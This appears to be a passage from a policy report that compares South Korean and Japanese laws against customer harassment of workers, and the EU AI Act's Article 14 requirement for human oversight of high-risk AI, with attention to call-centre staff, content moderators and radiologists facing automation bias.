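Some governments require employers to act on customer abuse. Since 18 October 2018, South Korea's Occupational Safety and Health Act has required employers of customer-facing workers to take preventive steps, such as asking callers not to be abusive and preparing a manual for staff. If abuse harms a worker's health or seems likely to, the employer must take measures such as stopping the work temporarily, moving the worker to another task or extending their breaks. Employers may not punish a worker for asking for this protection. Parliament later extended the protection to workers in other jobs.

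The Korean law gives agents a right to a kind of break that researchers have not yet tested, but it applies mainly after something has gone wrong. It does not limit how many hostile customers an agent may get in a day or require a company to consider how its chatbot will change the mix of cases agents handle. In the union federation's survey, seven years after the law took effect, call-centre workers still reported more complaints after AI arrived. The survey had no comparison group, so it does not show that the law failed, since workers might have been worse off without it.

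Japan's national duty is much newer. Parliament passed the law in June 2025, and since 1 October 2026 employers have had to take measures against customer harassment, including a clear policy, a place where workers can seek advice, and a proper response to incidents. Two months is too short to judge its effect. The duty covers only conduct that goes beyond what is socially acceptable and harms the working environment, so a long day of difficult but polite disputes would not count.

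Neither law fits content moderation well. A moderator who watches a video of a killing has usually not been harassed by a customer, and the person who posted the video may not know that the moderator exists.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is about the quality of decisions, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware that they may trust it too readily, and override or stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

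Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Article 14 does not yet apply to medical image-reading software under either timetable, and there is no record of its effect on radiologists. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that monitors and evaluates workers, but not ordinary customer service chatbots or content moderation software.

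Article 14 does not specify how many cases an overseer may handle, how often they should see a normal one, or how a hospital should check that they would notice an error. Awareness alone may not be enough, since the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues seem to have misread withheld predictions despite an explicit warning. A hospital could teach its radiologists about automation bias and give them a working override button, yet still ask them to check thousands of closed scans in a row.
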